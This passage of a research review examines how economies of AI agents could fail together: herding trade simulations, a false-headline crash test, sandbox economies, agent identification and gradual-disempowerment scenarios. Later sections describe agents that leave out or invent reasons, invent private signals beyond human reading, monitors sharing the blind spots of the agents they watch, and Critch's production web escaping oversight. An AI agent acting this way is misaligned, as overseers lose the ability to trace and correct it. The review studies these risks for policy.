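Ten clients are then equivalent to 1.8 independent decision-makers, and a million clients are equivalent to 2.0. Adding more clients barely increases this number, because it approaches 1 ÷ ρ as *N* grows. Adding providers increases it only a little more.

| Providers' market shares | Chance that two clients share a provider | Independent decision-makers |
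|---|---|---|
| As in consumer chatbots | 66% | 2.0 |
| As in sales to businesses | 28% | 2.7 |
| Very many small providers | 0% | 3.5 |

The last row shows how much the providers' models resemble one another. Even if no two clients shared a provider, a million of them would count as fewer than four people. The 66% is only a stand-in, because it describes chatbot use, which includes homework and recipes. Nobody knows whether the money that agents manage is divided among providers in the same way.

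### What sets off the selling

In Kohli's model, such a group mostly doesn't cause market-wide crashes. If the agents' shared model starts ranking one company above another, they sell the second and buy the first. Both prices move, perhaps by too much, but the index of all shares barely changes.

Market-wide selling came from automatic risk controls instead. Some of Kohli's agents sell shares whenever the market becomes more volatile. Suppose a client has $60,000 in shares and the agent aims to keep the portfolio's volatility at 12% a year. If its estimate of volatility doubles to 24%, it sells half the shares, worth $30,000. Every agent with this rule uses the same recent prices, so they all sell together. Their sales make prices more volatile, which raises the agents' estimates and triggers more sales. Other agents halve a client's holdings after a loss of more than 15%, which can start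 a similar loop.

The model simulates 20 shares and draws on S&P 500 companies' returns from 1990 to 2022. Prices respond to the square root of the agents' unabsorbed orders, so four times the selling moves the price twice as far. Kohli measured severe five-day falls caused by the agents, using the size of fall that only 1% of periods exceeded. These falls grew roughly with the square root of the agents' share of the market. They were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as with an older type of automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates.

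Kohli also replayed the market crash of early 2020, when the S&P 500 fell by about a third. In that replay, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points.

This type of selling has a precedent in the crash of October 1987. By then, investors had put $60 billion to $90 billion under "portfolio insurance", a formula for selling as prices fell. The shared formula was enough to make them sell together, without a shared AI model.

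Kohli then tested remedies by rerunning the same simulated history with one thing changed. Spreading clients across more providers increased the severe falls by only 0.2%, and adding random noise to the agents' views backfired. Three other measures together reduced the falls by 63% without measurable harm to clients: giving the agents different risk thresholds, spreading their trades over several days, and limiting their combined trading with a circuit breaker. Different thresholds worked best against the volatility rule, while spreading out trades worked best against the rule that sells after losses.

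A regulator could watch for the danger without seeing anyone's portfolio, because the calculation needs only public prices and the platforms' total buying and selling. Kohli combined these into an index of fragility. Across 240 simulated economies, the index explained 56% of the variation in severe falls in cases it had not been fitted to. The correlation of views explained 12%, and the concentration of providers explained none.

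Much of this depends on Kohli's agents being equations rather than running language models, with opinions that lead to only small departures from a client's long-term portfolio. With opinions that weak, it isn't surprising that the choice of provider hardly affects the whole market. A real model might respond to alarming news by advising every client to sell all their shares and hold cash. Since that would be a shared opinion rather than a mechanical rule, having more providers might then help. The fragility index also passed its test in economies built from the same equations, so it may do worse in a real one.

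Concentration still matters if a provider fails. In Kohli's model, one compromised provider did about 5.7 times as much damage in a concentrated market as in a diversified one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly argues that running more trading agents on one model does not spread the risk and makes the model a more valuable target. It recommends using different models, separating the agents into groups, or blocking catastrophic trades before they happen. Kohli's result that more providers do not help applies to ordinary market falls, so it does not contradict this argument.

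### One headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena gave three language models from different companies a position in a single stock and recorded what each did when prices fell or news arrived. Then they put hundreds of agents that copied these decisions into a simulated market.

All three models sold everything after one false headline. They did the same when given the text of a real hoax from 2000, a fake press release that cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. With 400 agents in the simulated market, the false headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order, and the orders arrived at nearly the same time. The models came from three companies, so having several providers would not have prevented this rush to sell.

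The agents could also make an ordinary crash worse. In a simulated fall the size of the 2010 Flash Crash, 400 agents running a model that sold when prices dropped deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%, even though none of them had received false news.

The trading pause that US exchanges apply to single shares did not start in any of 300 runs with the false headline. Two controls on the agents themselves prevented the crashes. One froze an agent's orders automatically, without waiting for the language model to respond, and the other was a limit on losses that the model could not override. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found that none described the automatic freeze. Seven of the designs came with code, none of which enforced a limit on losses or holdings outside the model.

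The result shows that language models can all make the same mistake together. It does not show that they are more gullible than traders, since people fell for the Emulex hoax as well. The number 400 can't be applied directly to a real exchange, because its effect depends on the size of the agents' orders relative to everyone else's in the simulation. The agents also copied decisions that the models had made alone. A model that knew hundreds of others had read the same headline might sell even faster, or might wait to buy from them at a low price.

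The two simulations are more alike than they first seem. Wang and Saxena's market has only one share, and Kohli also found that shared opinions lead to crowding in individual shares. They disagree about what language models would do if the whole market fell. Kohli mostly leaves the selling to fixed rules, while some of Wang and Saxena's models sold simply because the price had dropped.

### Project Logos

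The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is preparing an experiment relevant to this question with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It announced the experiment on June 4, 2026 in *Project Logos* (2026). Two months earlier, the Bank of England had rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It told the committee that its tests would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

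In Project Logos, language models will manage portfolios in a simulated market, alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will give both groups the same information and constraints and compare how they invest over time. They also want to find out which conditions make the models' decisions more or less alike. They have not yet reported any results.

If the language models move into cash together when the news is bad, Kohli's assumption of weak opinions would look doubtful, and the choice of provider would matter more. If they mostly switch between shares, regulators would have better reason to concentrate on the automatic rules. But a portfolio manager decides what to own over days or months, while a market maker decides many times a second whether to keep quoting. So Project Logos will provide little evidence about Hall's other concern, that trading agents might stop supplying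 quotes when other investors need them most.

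## Which lessons carry over to AI agents

Nobody has yet seen a large market of AI agents fail, so the case for preparing for one rests mostly on older machine-run markets. The argument from precedent has four premises:

1. In some domains, AI agents will come to make most transactions.
2. Agents that each work as intended can still fail together.
3. Earlier machine-run markets stayed tolerable only where people had records, knew who was taking part and could stop the activity.
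4. Agent economies will lack these three things unless someone builds them in.

If all four are true, people should build these things in before agents dominate, while they can still run the market without them.

### Will agents take over whole markets?

In the British survey, only about two of 105 financial firms let agents act with little supervision. The first premise also depends on people letting agents spread. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes scenarios in which AI gradually takes over for including only feedback that speeds the process up. People also organize against technologies they fear, whether or not the fear is justified. He borrows from a history of warfare the idea that an invention makes something possible but people decide whether to use it.

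In share trading, each firm automated because its rivals had, and nobody decided for the market as a whole. Opposition is also less likely when the public can't see the technology, and few investors noticed that a program was splitting up their fund's orders. The premise has to hold only in some domains, most likely those with many small, repetitive deals. Jedlička's criticism counts against treating the outcome as inevitable, but the argument's conclusion also assumes that people can still change course.

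*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents could push people out of bargaining. Suppose two travelers want the same hotel room. Their agents negotiate, and one gives up the room for a payment it can spend on its owner's other requests. Few people would bother with such a deal, but agents could make thousands of them. Tomašev and colleagues expect owners to want ever faster bargaining, and call the result high-frequency negotiation.

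Much of the extra effort could be wasted. Suppose two agents are dividing a gain of $100, and $5 of extra computing gets an agent $60 instead of $50 if the other doesn't match it. If both spend the $5, they split the gain evenly and each owner keeps $45. Neither can safely stop, because an agent that saves its $5 while the other spends gets only $40.

The comparison with high-frequency trading is inexact. Trading firms race because an exchange handles messages in order of arrival. In a negotiation, the order matters only if several agents want the last room or a buyer takes the first offer. Agents in the simulated restaurant market did usually take the first offer, but an agent's owner could tell it to collect offers for a minute before choosing. This would remove much of the advantage of speed without changing the rest of the market.

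### Failing together outside finance

The Flash Crash and the $23 million biology book show that the second premise can be true of simple programs. A language model would probably have noticed the price of the book, but recognizing a problem doesn't help if each agent's best response makes it worse. For example, an agent that correctly foresees a wave of selling has a reason to sell first.

Expert investors have also failed together. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) gives the example of August 2007, when one or more large funds had to sell shares quickly. The sales moved prices and caused losses at many other funds that had no formal connection but had chosen similar portfolios.

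The consequences could be worse in other industries. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) imagine a power grid in which agents run household devices, pool the output of many homes and trade electricity. An optimistic weather forecast leads some trading agents to buy. Their buying raises the price, which leads others to buy. News sites report the rise and still more agents buy, until the price has little to do with the cost of generating power.

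Agents could also strain the grid itself. Suppose 100,000 homes have batteries that each draw 5 kilowatts, and the agents controlling them all start charging when the price drops below 10 cents. Demand then jumps by 500 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. Grid operators have to keep supply and demand in balance from second to second, and they can't undo a blackout afterwards the way an exchange can cancel trades.

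Using different kinds of agents, the usual remedy for a monoculture, would not necessarily help and could create new problems if some of the added agents are hostile. Darius and colleagues expect bubbles of unpredictable size in a market with trend followers, agents that bet against trends, and manipulators that make small purchases to fake the start of a trend and then sell to the followers.

In their other scenario, which involves no prices, agents acting for welfare offices and claimants share judgments about who is reliable. An early mistake about one claimant spreads from agent to agent, producing a social score that nobody designed.

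Nobody has observed these scenarios. They assume far more automation than today's grids have, and a price bubble need not cause a blackout as long as human operators can disconnect some of the demand. The scenarios make the second premise plausible outside finance but don't show how often such failures would occur.

### Records, known participants and a way to stop

The word "only" makes the third premise too strong. Automated advertising kept growing even though auditors could match just 12% of the ad showings they studied, and Amazon survived the biology book without an audit trail. A more accurate premise is that repairing harm required records, known participants and the power to stop activity. After the Flash Crash, exchanges could cancel more than 20,000 trades because they knew who had traded what with whom. British advertisers couldn't reclaim the missing 15% of their money because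 nobody could tell who had it.

Companies have their own reasons to build some of this, which counts against the fourth premise. Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives agents a common way to exchange messages, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects them to tools and data. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that large agent markets also need reliable identification and billing, and that no single party may be able to see the state of the whole system. A company will pay for logs that help it fix its own agents, but it gains little by making them match a competitor's. The advertising platforms had the same incentives. So the premise is more convincing for shared records than for each firm's own logs and kill switches.

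Even if all four premises hold, it might be better to wait. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay about a related risk, suggests responding to problems as they emerge, when people will understand them better and have more capable AI to help. Early rules can also do harm. Canada's fee on trading messages, for example, was followed by wider spreads.

Waiting is also risky, because safeguards can take years to build. The SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail 20 days after the Flash Crash, but the system was not complete until 14 years later. It makes sense to build identification and records early, since nobody can go back and record what an agent did last year. Thresholds for a halt can wait until there is some experience to base them on, because an operator can change them in an afternoon.

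### Comparing the conditions

The remedies used in older markets relied on conditions that agent economies may not share.

| Condition | Lesson that relies on it | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Common venue and clock | Halt the market when prices move too far | Fails unless agents deal on a shared platform |
| Standard messages | Check orders before they leave | Holds in part |
| Reversible transactions | Cancel trades that went badly wrong | Holds in part |
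| Clear measure of harm | Watch for abnormal outcomes | Fails in many cases |
| Fixed rules | Test a program before using it | Holds in part |
| Responsible owner | Make someone answer for the program | Holds if agents are identifiable |

A circuit breaker needs an operator that sees the trades and can stop them. If a merchant's agent and a supplier's agent exchange messages directly, there may be no such operator. A large platform that hosts both agents could be that operator, but it could not stop deals made elsewhere.

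Order checks work because the messages are simple. An exchange member's software can reject an order for a million shares by looking at one number. But an agent might offer to buy 500 kettles at $9 each, provided the supplier takes back unsold ones and gets first refusal on the next two orders. The protocols standardize how agents deliver this offer, but the checking software still has to work out how much money is at risk.

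Some bad deals between agents would be easy to undo. A supplier can refund an order it hasn't shipped, and Tomašev and colleagues propose automated systems that put suspicious transactions on hold. But nobody can take back a trade secret once an agent has revealed it.

It will often be hard to tell that something has gone wrong, as it was with the kettle at $17.80, and harder still when the outcome isn't a price. If the agents of twenty landlords turn down the same tenant, each may have a plausible reason, and the tenant may never learn that the agents relied on one another's judgments. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) asks whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced could reach anyone with the authority to correct it. He thinks the most likely arrangement is a few platforms that govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between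 platforms. He would rather divide the powers among several institutions, as markets do.

Testing relies on the program behaving tomorrow as it does today. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a fund whose trading model retrains every month and relies on another company's language model. The supplier can change that model without the fund noticing, even when every part of the system is working. Of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI, only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it.

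Aldridge and Krawciw propose to keep measuring how much a program's results depend on its response to costs. Suppose a merchant's agent buys 100 kettles a day from the cheaper of two suppliers. One always charges $10, while the other charges $9 on half the days and $11 on the rest. The agent spends $950 a day on average, $50 less than if it ignored prices. If an updated model starts to favor one supplier, the $50 saving shrinks. The merchant can detect this from prices and orders, without looking inside the model. The method has been tried only on synthetic data, and it would not reveal that the merchant's pricing agent had begun to coordinate with a rival's.

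### Who answers for an agent?

The lesson about owners carries over best to AI agents. Aldridge and Krawciw cite a tribunal that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot. The case was simple because the airline clearly ran the chatbot.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a harder example. An AI agent offers to speed up its user's home internet, and the user taps "Yes". The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents. Months later, the FBI tells the user that the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

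Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin from thick identification of AI agents. Thin identification links every action to a responsible person, much as banks must check who their customers are. Thick identification separates the agents from one another, so that the law can penalize the one that misbehaved. Finance offers a model for thin identification but not for thick, because a trading firm's program has never needed its own legal identity.

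To solve both problems, Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold money, make contracts and be sued, and an action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The agents in charge would have reason to guard the certificate, because a careless subordinate could lose the money and computing power they need. Linking the certificate to an owner uses familiar law. Whether agents would organize themselves into well-run companies is much less certain, and Arbel and colleagues expect governments would have to make A-corps compulsory.

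### Limiting the connection to the human economy

Tomašev and colleagues also want to limit how freely agent markets connect to the rest of the economy. They call such a market a sandbox economy and its degree of connection its permeability. For example, agents might pay one another in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

Suppose agents hold $10 million of this currency and can convert 5% of it a day. If a malfunction makes them all try to cash out, only $500,000 can leave on the first day, so people have time to look for the cause. But the limit also gives each agent a reason to cash out before the others, just as investors may rush to sell before a trading halt.

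A completely sealed market would be useless, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that buys a kettle has to have it delivered to somebody's kitchen, and an agent that switches on a battery affects the power grid whatever currency it uses. No single company controls how permeable the market is, because a platform with strict limits would lose customers to one without them. The limits would need an agreement among platforms or a legal requirement. Tomašev and colleagues recommend trying such markets on a small scale first, for example to manage a university campus's energy or a city's delivery vehicles.

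### Reading what agents write

Agents may be easier to follow than trading programs in one respect, because they often negotiate in ordinary language. An investigator who finds a message offering 500 kettles at $9 can read it without a technical manual. The message is also good evidence of what the agents agreed, whatever the reason for the offer.

The agents' written record is weaker evidence of why they agreed. In the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues, the models' written plans affected their prices, but models that wrote about price wars barely retaliated. Readers of the plans would have learned something about the models' caution but overestimated how strongly they would retaliate. An agent might also leave out a reason or invent one, and Brunnermeier warns that people may be unable to verify an AI agent's aims from outside.

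Agents may also stop using ordinary language. Darius and colleagues review experiments in which agents trained together invented their own signals. These signals tend to be short and efficient because the training rewards success at the task but doesn't reward being understood by people. A company could require its agents to use plain language, but this would slow them down somewhat, and its rivals might not impose the same requirement.

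### Using AI to watch AI

People can also use AI to follow what happens in these markets. Financial regulators, including the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, are building agents because they struggle to hire enough staff, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, recommends automated monitoring that can halt an agent or call in a person while a failure is still unfolding. Tomašev and colleagues suggest three layers of oversight: programs that enforce basic rules and flag anything odd, a second set of programs that investigates and can freeze a transaction, and human experts who handle only the hardest cases.

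AI monitoring would help most with volume, since an AI system could read every message in the London trading data, but a regulator would still need a legal right to the messages. A monitor's explanation of another agent's decision may also be as unreliable as the agent's own.

Monitors can also share the blind spots of the agents they watch. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of harmful deals. Together they miss one harmful deal in 1,000 if their mistakes are independent, but 100 in 1,000 if they run on the same model and make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that such a failure looks like success, because every agent reaches the same conclusion and none reports a problem. A regulator that used the same model as the firms it supervised could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

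### Could an economy stop serving people?

An agent economy might run smoothly while doing less and less for people. AI researcher Andrew Critch explores this possibility through a thought experiment about a "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

Companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another until they need nothing from outside the group. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Goods are plentiful and cheap, so nobody can prove in court that consumers have suffered. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies too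 much to stop them. The machines eventually use up the land, water and air that people need to survive.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their work before managers do. In another, banks keep up by automating, and governments demand detailed reports. This time the records exist, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries loosen theirs or fall behind. The ending stays the same because competition drives each version, regardless of who takes each step. Critch compares this to a group that reaches a restaurant no matter who walks in front.

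Critch's story doesn't fully explain why companies would stop serving their owners. A company can build factories as fast as its rivals and still pay dividends. Perhaps one board after another would stop reviewing its software's decisions because reviews slow a company down. Those decisions could then drift from what the owners want. But a government could require every company to keep the reviews, and the story holds only if such efforts fail everywhere.

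Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. In their view, if AI takes over that work, people could gradually lose their influence without any AI system trying to seize power. Jedlička objects that people in this scenario put up no meaningful opposition.

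*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government that lives on taxes from AI to one that lives on oil. Such a government has less reason to look after its citizens, so the paper proposes passing a tax on AI before that incentive disappears. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a well-established democracy before it found any. Its example weakens the claim that such income makes governments neglect people, though it supports having strong institutions in place first.

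People may also keep their influence as owners, though this would do little for those who own nothing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if wages disappeared, income would go to whoever owned the machines, and by default those owners would be people. Governments could tax anything the AI systems earned. According to the essay, extreme concentration of power in a few people's hands is much more likely than a world in which well-behaved AI leaves everyone powerless.

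Customers could steer production too. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) uses a 1939 theorem by Leonid Kantorovich to describe an economy in which nobody works. Suppose an automated factory has 100 hours of machine time. A toaster takes one hour and sells for $12, while a kettle takes two hours and sells for $20. The factory makes 100 toasters, worth $1,200, because 50 kettles would bring in only $1,000. If customers will pay $26 for a kettle, 50 kettles are worth $1,300 and the factory switches. Purchases work like votes, though the rich have more of them and people without income have none. The model assumes that the economy's goal is to supply consumers, which stops being true in Critch's story.

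Even if each person had a loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to cooperate. In the discussion *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a speaker who co-wrote the disempowerment paper gives the example of an arms race. AI diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might compete to make threats they can't withdraw. The speaker is unsure which, and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter.

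The older markets only partly support these fears. Machines took over share trading and advertising, but people still owned the firms, collected the profits and bought the products, and a judge could order Google to change its auctions. But ownership protects people only while they can check what they are owed. British publishers owned their ad slots and still could not trace all the money advertisers spent on them.
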